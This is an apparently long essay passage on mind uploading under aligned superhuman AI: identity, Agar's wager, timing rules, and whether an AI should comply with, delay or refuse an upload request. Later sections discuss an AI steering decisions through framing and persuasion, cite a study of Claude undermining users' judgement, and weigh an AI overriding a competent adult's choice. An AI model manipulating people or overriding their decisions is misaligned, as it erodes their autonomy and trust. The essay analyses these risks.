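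In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom separates two problems. In "shallow redundancy", AI takes over people's jobs. Bostrom's answer is to build a culture of leisure, in which people learn to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. In "deep redundancy", effort becomes pointless even in people's free time. Tiny machines could exercise their muscles while they slept, and AI could edit knowledge into their brains without study. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* adds parenting as an example, since parents who raised their own children would be doing them some harm if an AI nanny would always do better.

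Bostrom is fairly optimistic. He thinks life could contain so much pleasure and beauty that people might not mind having less purpose. AI could also set challenges suited to each person, which he calls artificial purpose. Mountaineers already accept something similar when they climb a peak that a helicopter could reach.

Some people would want their efforts to make a difference to someone else. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review: Deep Utopia* describes one of Bostrom's solutions, in which one person promises to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb matters to somebody. The review calls this gimmicky. Religious rituals are a better example, because a robot can't fast on a believer's behalf. Similarly, only a woman's descendants can honour her wish that they remember her.

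According to Hammerton, Bostrom also questions whether a meaningful life has to produce anything good. If it does, as the philosopher Thaddeus Metz thinks, then life would lose much of its meaning in a world where AI produces everything. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but notes that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against rival theories. Bostrom also doesn't explain how to weigh pleasure against meaning, which readers would need to know to decide whether one could make up for the loss of the other.

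The Astral Codex Ten reviewer doubts that sport would survive. If everyone had a robot body, the richest competitor could buy the best one and win. Religion might suffer too if superhuman minds worked out which faith, if any, was true. The reviewer prefers "utopia-free zones", an idea Bostrom mentions only briefly, where AI would not rescue anyone and climbers could die.

Ginevra Davis, who reviewed the book for Arena Magazine, objected that the people in Bostrom's utopia remain too human. She argued that anyone who lived to see such a world would change and want to change. Hanson, similarly, was more interested in what far more capable creatures would do than in how someone like Bostrom would pass the time, and he thought it unlikely that people like us would stay rich, peaceful and in control for long. He also thought Bostrom's book reflected the values of modern Western academics and had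 little to offer people who cared most about honour or having many descendants.

Uploading doesn't solve the problem of purpose, and could make it worse. An upload has no muscles to train, and AI might edit new skills directly into its brain. Backups would also take the danger out of climbing Everest. A climber could delete them, but they are one of the main reasons to upload. But uploads could enter virtual worlds whose rules they couldn't change from inside. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer imagines someone spending a century as Napoleon, with little or no memory of any other life. Uploading would make this easier, but whoever hosts the upload would need the power to remove and restore memories, and could easily abuse it.

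### A continuing say for humans

An aligned AI has to work out what people would want on reflection. Emulations might help by serving as a detailed record of particular people's values, or by taking part in a centuries-long debate about humanity's future.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion argues that a person's values may be almost as complicated as their whole mind, so finding out exactly what they would want might require running that mind. Another replies that there may be correct methods for turning vague feelings and conflicting wishes into clear preferences, and that an AI could discover these methods without emulating anyone. The first view is probably too strong for most decisions. People often predict what their friends want without emulating their brains, and an AI could do much better. An exact emulation would matter mainly when a small difference in someone's values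 could change the answer.

A record also needs to stay the same, but an emulation that learns changes with experience. An emulation prevented from learning would keep its original values but couldn't follow an argument that took days to understand.

Living people can already supply much of what an emulation would. An AI can ask all eight billion of them what they want, and with better medicine they could also take part in a debate lasting centuries. Existing AI models have learned from a great deal of human writing and can describe what many kinds of people care about. The models may describe some groups badly, particularly people who write little, but interviewing those people would cost far less than uploading them.

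Emulations would be uniquely useful for testing whether a person's values converge with further thought. Researchers could start 100 copies from the same saved state, give them the same arguments in different orders and compare their conclusions. If 95 agreed, that would be good evidence of what the person would want on reflection. If they split evenly, the person might have no single considered view for an AI to find. Running 100 copies for a week would cost about $670 million at the early price. If emulations are conscious, it would also create 100 people, and someone would have to decide what happened to them afterwards.

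A few emulations could not speak for everyone. *3. Uploading*, an essay on AI and ethics, points out that uploads wouldn't automatically share the values of other people, or of one another, because humans don't. One participant in the LessWrong discussion worries that choosing the first uploads for their skill in philosophy would produce far too many atheists. An upload would also have no more power than a living person to make an AI or a government listen, and might have less if its host could pause it.

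### Which reasons remain

The table covers the case where superhuman AI is aligned and uploading works. The last column shows whether each purpose would fail if emulations behaved like people but had no experiences.

| Purpose | Effect of superhuman AI on the case for uploading | Main alternative | Fails if uploads aren't conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Almost removes it | AI | No |
| Making AI safe | Almost removes it | The aligned AI's own work | No |
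| Escaping death, for living people | Weakens it greatly | Medicine | Yes |
| Reviving preserved people | Strengthens it | Repairing the brain, if possible | Yes |
| Keeping pace with AI | Weakens it, since few people would need to | AI teachers and brain enhancement | Partly |
| New kinds of experience | Weakens it for better moods, but not for new senses or bodies | Neuroscience | Yes |
| Physical safety | Weakens it | Vaccines, clean air and fewer accidents | Yes |
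| Space travel | Leaves it unchanged for travellers, but removes it for exploration | Robot probes and longer lives | For travellers |
| A continuing say | Leaves it roughly unchanged | Living people and AI models | Only for participants, not for a record |

An unconscious emulation could have served the two purposes that AI almost removes. Most of the stronger remaining reasons for uploading depend on the upload having experiences, which no known test can establish. By uploading without knowing this, a healthy person would risk a life that medicine might extend for centuries, while a person in storage has much less to lose.

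## How an aligned AI should answer a request to be uploaded

Suppose someone sincerely asks an aligned superhuman AI to upload them, and the AI can do it. The AI is meant to act as the person would want on reflection, but that gives little guidance if they might change their mind after more thought. An AI could correct its mistakes with most requests, but uploading destroys the brain, so a mistake would be permanent. The AI would also know far more than the person about the procedure and the alternatives, so they would depend on it for almost all their information about the choice.

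Even so, the AI might not know whether the person would survive. If it did find the answer, people would have to trust it, since no proof checker could confirm that an upload was the same person.

### Whether the upload would be the same person

An upload could be conscious and still not be the person who asked for it. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) describes an optimistic view that the upload is the original person and a pessimistic view that it is somebody else. If the pessimistic view is right, the procedure kills the person and creates something like a digital twin.

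The pessimists' argument starts with a scanner that copies Dave's brain without harming it. Afterwards there is a biological Dave and a digital one. Most people would say the biological Dave is the real one and should keep Dave's house and friends. But if the digital Dave is only a copy while the biological one is alive, it is hard to see how destroying the biological brain would turn the copy into Dave.

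Optimists can reply that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely. The digital Dave would then be Dave only if the biological one was gone, which makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to someone else. Chalmers thinks it is better to reply that Dave survives as both, as he might if surgeons put each half of his brain in a new body. This reply draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that psychological continuity is what matters, rather than strict identity. *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* applies Parfit's view to life extension, including uploading.

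The optimists' argument uses the same gradual replacement as Chalmers' thought experiment about consciousness, replacing 1 percent of Dave's brain a month. No single month's change seems large enough to kill him, so he should still be Dave after 100 months. If he would also survive the same process in a day, or a minute, it is hard to say why he wouldn't survive an instant replacement. Pessimists can answer that the intermediate stages matter, just as a ship stays the same ship when its owners replace it plank by plank, while a duplicate built from scratch is a new one.

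Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a destructive upload. He is confident that gradual replacement is the safest method, though some philosophers think it raises all the same problems. The method AI is likely to offer first is about as far from gradual as possible, since the brain would be dead and chemically fixed, and months might pass before the emulation ran.

Philosophers are split on a similar case. A 2009 survey asked 931 of them about a machine that destroys a person and rebuilds them elsewhere from new matter. According to Chalmers, 38 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 percent towards the view that the person dies. Those who thought identity depends on psychology favoured survival by 67 percent to 22, while those who thought it depends on biology favoured death by 70 percent to 12. A survey can't settle the question,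 but an AI couldn't honestly tell anyone that they were almost certain to survive unless it had a much better argument than these philosophers.

The AI should also find out what the person hopes to gain. A mother who mainly wants her children to have a parent might be content with a digital twin, but someone who wants to see the next century would not be.

### Agar's wager

Agar (2011) argued in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* that uploading would be irrational for almost anyone who wasn't sure that computers can think. He called the argument Searle's Wager, after the philosopher John Searle. Searle had argued that a computer only manipulates symbols, like a man who doesn't understand Chinese but writes convincing replies in it by following a rule book.

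| | The upload is you, and is conscious | The upload is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| You refuse | You live, with any improvements a biological brain can have | You live, with the same improvements |
| You upload | You live, with much greater improvements | You are dead |

Agar argues that uploading is a bad bet even for someone who is 80 percent confident that computers can think. In *Searle's Wager*, Neil Levy objected that people can't avoid every action that might kill them, because too many ordinary actions might. *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014) reports that Agar conceded the point but replied that the risk from uploading was large, because intelligent people with the same evidence reject the idea that computers can think. He imagined an all-knowing being who offers people a small prize if their philosophical views are right and kills them if they are wrong, and he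 wouldn't have taken that bet even though he was fairly sure of his own views.

The blog post objects that this bet only restates the wager. The bet also makes the wager look stronger than it is, because anyone would refuse to risk their life for a small prize, whereas a person might gain a great deal from a successful upload. Let B be the value of staying biological, U the value of a successful upload and p the chance that uploading succeeds. If death counts as zero, uploading is worth the risk when pU > B. At 80 percent confidence, a successful upload only has to be more than 1.25 times as good as staying biological.

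Agar did not think uploading would be much better than modestly improving a biological brain. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the average payout is the same, because the first million buys most of what they want. He expected modest improvements to satisfy most desires in the same way. The radical improvements possible after uploading might even remove desires that people want to keep, such as a parent's concern for their children. Levy thought people who already had the modest improvements might see more value in the radical ones.

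Medicine developed by AI changes the comparison more than either argument does. Suppose a healthy 30-year-old would otherwise live another 50 years, a successful upload would last 1,000, and every year is equally valuable. Uploading would then be worthwhile if p is above 5 percent. If AI could instead keep the person alive for Bostrom's 1,400 years, uploading would not be worthwhile at any value of p. Safer computers might extend the upload's life to 10,000 years and lower the threshold to 14 percent, but only for someone who thought 10,000 years was about seven times as good as 1,400.

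On the same assumptions, uploading would be worthwhile for a patient with six months to live if p was only slightly above 0.05 percent. Agar accepted that uploading could be rational for the terminally ill, but expected few of them to face the choice because life extension would probably come first. The blog post points out that which technology was likely to arrive first makes no difference to a patient who has only one of them.

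### When it is better to wait

The wager treats uploading as a single choice, but a healthy person who declines this year can ask again next year. Let p now be the chance that uploading today would preserve what matters to the person, p′ the chance if they upload in a year, and m the chance that they die before then. Waiting works only if the person survives the year and the later upload succeeds, so it gives the better chance when

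(1 − m)p′ > p

| Chance of dying within the year | p must rise by more than | If p is 40 percent now, p′ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent | 40.04 percent |
| 1 percent | 1 percent | 40.4 percent |
| 10 percent | 11 percent | 44 percent |
| 30 percent | 43 percent | 57 percent |
| 60 percent | 150 percent | 100 percent, which is impossible |

A healthy person should therefore wait for almost any improvement. A patient with a 60 percent chance of dying within the year should wait only if p′ is more than 2.5 times p.

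The AI can often apply this rule without knowing whether an upload is the same person. Suppose p = ec, where e is the chance that the emulation is faithful enough, and c is the chance that a faithful emulation would be conscious and would continue the person. Another year of engineering might raise e to e′ but would probably leave c unchanged. If so, c cancels, and waiting is better when (1 − m)e′ > e. Doubts about consciousness and identity still affect whether to upload at all, but they have little effect on when to do it.

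Since e′ can't exceed 100 percent, waiting can help only if e is below 1 − m. The patient with a 60 percent risk of death gains nothing by waiting once the AI is more than 40 percent confident in the engineering. Someone with a 0.1 percent risk could gain by waiting until the AI's confidence reached 99.9 percent. These confidence estimates would be unreliable if nobody could check the builder's work. For healthy people, c might also improve eventually, for example if gradual replacement became possible.

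The rule measures only the chance of success. It leaves out whether the year of waiting would be good or miserable, and the risk that a new law or a lack of money will take the option away. Dementia or a brain tumour could destroy memories during that year, in which case p′ might be lower than p.

Some outcomes might be worse than death. *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, a LessWrong discussion that shares its title with Agar's paper, mentions the writer Gwern's warning that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture the copies. Suppose success is worth 1, death is worth 0 and such abuse is worth −50. With a 40 percent chance of success and a 1 percent chance of abuse, uploading is worth 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so even a dying person would do better to refuse. The −50 is invented, and nobody knows the real chance of abuse. But the AI should mention the danger to everyone who asks to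 be uploaded, and better protection from hosts would be another reason to wait.

### Preserving the brain instead

A dying person could also wait and have their brain preserved if they died before uploading became safer. If r is the chance that preservation eventually leads to a successful upload, waiting is better when

(1 − m)p′ + mr > p

Suppose an upload has a 30 percent chance of success now and would have a 50 percent chance later, but the patient has a 60 percent chance of dying before then. Without preservation, waiting gives a 20 percent chance of success, so the patient should upload now. If preservation at death would give the patient a 30 percent chance of being successfully uploaded later, it adds 18 points to the chance of success from waiting. That brings the total to 38 percent and makes waiting the better choice.

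The estimate of r has to cover everything that could go wrong. The practitioners surveyed by McKenzie and colleagues thought preservation was most likely to fail because the methods weren't good enough even in ideal conditions, because the patient was too far from a team, or because the team made mistakes. If a patient asked in advance, an AI could avoid much of the risk from distance and mistakes by arranging for a skilled team to wait nearby. Most respondents said they would be convinced that most long-term memories had survived if the brain's wiring could still be traced, but four of the 21 who answered said that no indirect measurement would convince them. Someone would also have to look after the brain and pay for the upload, perhaps decades later.

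Preservation has an advantage for people who doubt that an upload would be them, because doctors might one day be able to restart the original brain. Chalmers thinks it would be natural to see this as waking from a long coma. Scanning the brain would rule out restarting it. The practitioners thought repairing preserved brains with molecular machines was nearly as likely to be feasible as emulation, but neither is close.

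### Four policies and four people

The best way for an AI to answer a request to be uploaded depends on who is asking. The AI could simply comply, or it could advise the person and then comply if they still wanted to go ahead. It could also require a delay, during which the person would try reversible steps such as medical treatment, or it could refuse.

| | Comply | Advise, then comply | Require delay and reversible steps | Refuse |
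|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dying patient | The patient may not hear about preservation | Best | A long delay could be fatal | Removes what may be the last chance |
| Healthy 30-year-old | Risks centuries of life on an impulse | Reasonable, but hurried | Best, if the AI complies afterwards | Overrides a competent adult |
| Depressed person | The illness may be making the choice | Advice may not be enough | Best, starting with treatment | Wrong if the wish survives recovery |
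| Healthy child | Indefensible | The child can't properly judge the advice | Sensible if it lasts until adulthood | Best for now |

**The dying patient.** If a patient has a 60 percent chance of dying within a year and the risk is steady, they have about a 20 percent chance of dying during a compulsory three-month wait. The AI should explain the alternatives quickly, arrange for preservation in case the patient dies before being uploaded, and leave the decision to the patient. A patient in pain might reasonably choose to upload sooner than the timing rule recommends.

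A healthy 30-year-old who waits a year to upload has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of dying in that time, based on Bostrom's estimate of a 0.07 percent annual risk. They could use the year to take memory and personality tests whose results a faithful upload should match, and to see whether they still want to upload on good days as well as bad ones. They could also try other ways to get what they want. If they still asked after a year, the AI would have a weak case for refusing. They might care more about having new senses than about living for centuries, and people let healthy adults risk their lives for lesser reasons.

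**The depressed person.** Depression can make the future look worthless, so a person might ask to be uploaded without caring much whether they survived. If so, the request may be closer to a wish to die, and the AI should treat it as one. A faithful scan would also copy the depression. But a diagnosis alone doesn't make someone unable to decide. Under English law, for example, capacity depends on whether a patient can understand, remember and weigh the relevant facts and communicate a choice. If Amodei is right that powerful AI will cure most mental illness, treatment might take months, and the person might lose very little by trying it first. Someone who recovered and still wanted to upload should get the same answer as any other adult.

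A healthy eight-year-old can enjoy the idea of living in a computer without understanding what it would mean to lose their body. If they ask to be uploaded, the AI should suggest that they ask again as an adult, because the risk of waiting is small. An emulation of a child would also have to grow up, so it would need to simulate brain development as well as ordinary learning. A dying child is a harder case. Parents often consent to dangerous treatment when it offers the best chance of survival, and English courts let some children under 16 consent to treatment if they understand it well enough. The AI should generally favour preserving the child after death, which would leave time for the science to improve, though somebody would eventually have to decide on the child's behalf whether to upload them.

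These answers suggest a policy between advice and compulsory delay. The AI would always give advice, and would set the length of the delay by how much waiting increased the person's risk of dying. If the limit were a 1 percent chance of death, the dying patient would wait at most four days. A healthy person could wait 14 years, although one or two years would probably be enough.

People who ask to be uploaded may also differ from everyone else. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* reports a survey of 1,007 people in which those who believed in an afterlife and felt strongly that their lives mattered were the least likely to approve of uploading. Earlier research found more approval among people who feared death. The survey measured approval rather than requests, and it can't show why approval varied. But it gives the AI some reason to find out whether a person wants to be uploaded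 or mainly wants relief from fear or from a sense that their life is pointless.

### The limits of consent

Even a calm, well-informed adult might not be able to judge what life as an upload would be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices are hard to judge in advance because the experience teaches people something they couldn't learn any other way and changes what they want. Paul's example is becoming a vampire. Your friends who have become vampires all love it, but they now have a vampire's tastes, and you can't find out what it is like without becoming one.

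Uploading would be a harder choice than the ones Paul discusses, such as becoming a parent. The AI could report that 95 percent of previous uploads were glad they had done it, but uploads with no experiences would give the same answers. Paul suggests that people facing such choices can ask whether they want to discover who they will become. That question helps prospective parents because they will certainly be there to find out, but someone who uploads might not be.

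The AI's advice could also become the real reason for the decision. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A superhuman AI would probably be more persuasive still. It could persuade people without lying, by choosing which true facts to emphasise. For example, people often react differently to a 40 percent chance of survival and a 60 percent chance of death, although the two are the same.

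Asking people whether they liked the advice wouldn't reveal the problem. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations for signs that its model Claude was undermining users' judgement. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in those about personal matters such as relationships. Users also tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm.

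A better check would be for the AI to give similar people the same facts, but present the case for uploading first to half of them and the case against it first to the other half. If 60 percent of one group chose uploading and 30 percent of the other did, the order would have changed many people's decisions. The AI could then change its presentation until the order made little difference. This wouldn't detect a bias that affected both groups equally, so anyone considering uploading should also hear from a separately built AI and from people who have nothing to gain. A request repeated weeks later without prompting would be better evidence of what someone wants than a decision made at the end of a long conversation.

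### What published rules for AI imply

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. In one of his examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that understood Fred would see that he wants box B.

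Yudkowsky wanted an AI that served humanity as a whole to act where people's improved wishes agreed. Applied to one person's request, his idea could justify refusing an upload that the person would reject after more thought. It could also justify uploading someone who had said no, if the AI predicted that they would eventually say yes. Yudkowsky saw a danger in wishes that would be hard to explain to the person as they are now. He called this difficulty "distance", and a decision to give up one's brain could involve a lot of it.

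OpenAI's current rules reject that use of predictions. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, introduced a new version of its public guidance for how its models should behave. Under this guidance, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, models should point out overlooked consequences and help people reflect, but must not treat a prediction of what someone might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Mowshowitz bluntly summarizes this as warning people when they are being foolish and then letting them go ahead.

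For uploading, this supports advising and then complying, within the law and OpenAI's other limits. It clearly forbids uploading someone who has refused, but is less clear about compulsory delay. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the values also include minimising harm, and caring for people by considering their circumstances and following professional norms. Those values could justify treating a depressed person before uploading them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do when the values conflict, as they would here.

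Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on the model's character. It asks Claude to be very helpful while being honest, thoughtful and caring, and to avoid unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. When a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. This also suggests that an AI should advise the person and then comply, with more room for an exception if the person seems unwell. However, Anthropic says the constitution is for its general-access models and doesn't fully fit some specialised ones. An AI built to run a scanning plant might well be specialised, so the public would need to know which rules it followed.

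On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News. Under any of these rules, that would mean a doctor, a judge or a panel, not an AI, making the final decision to approve each scan. They couldn't check most of the AI's neuroscience and might approve whatever it recommended. But they could meet the person without the AI present, ask them to explain the risks in their own words, and find out whether a relative, an employer or the AI itself had pressured them.
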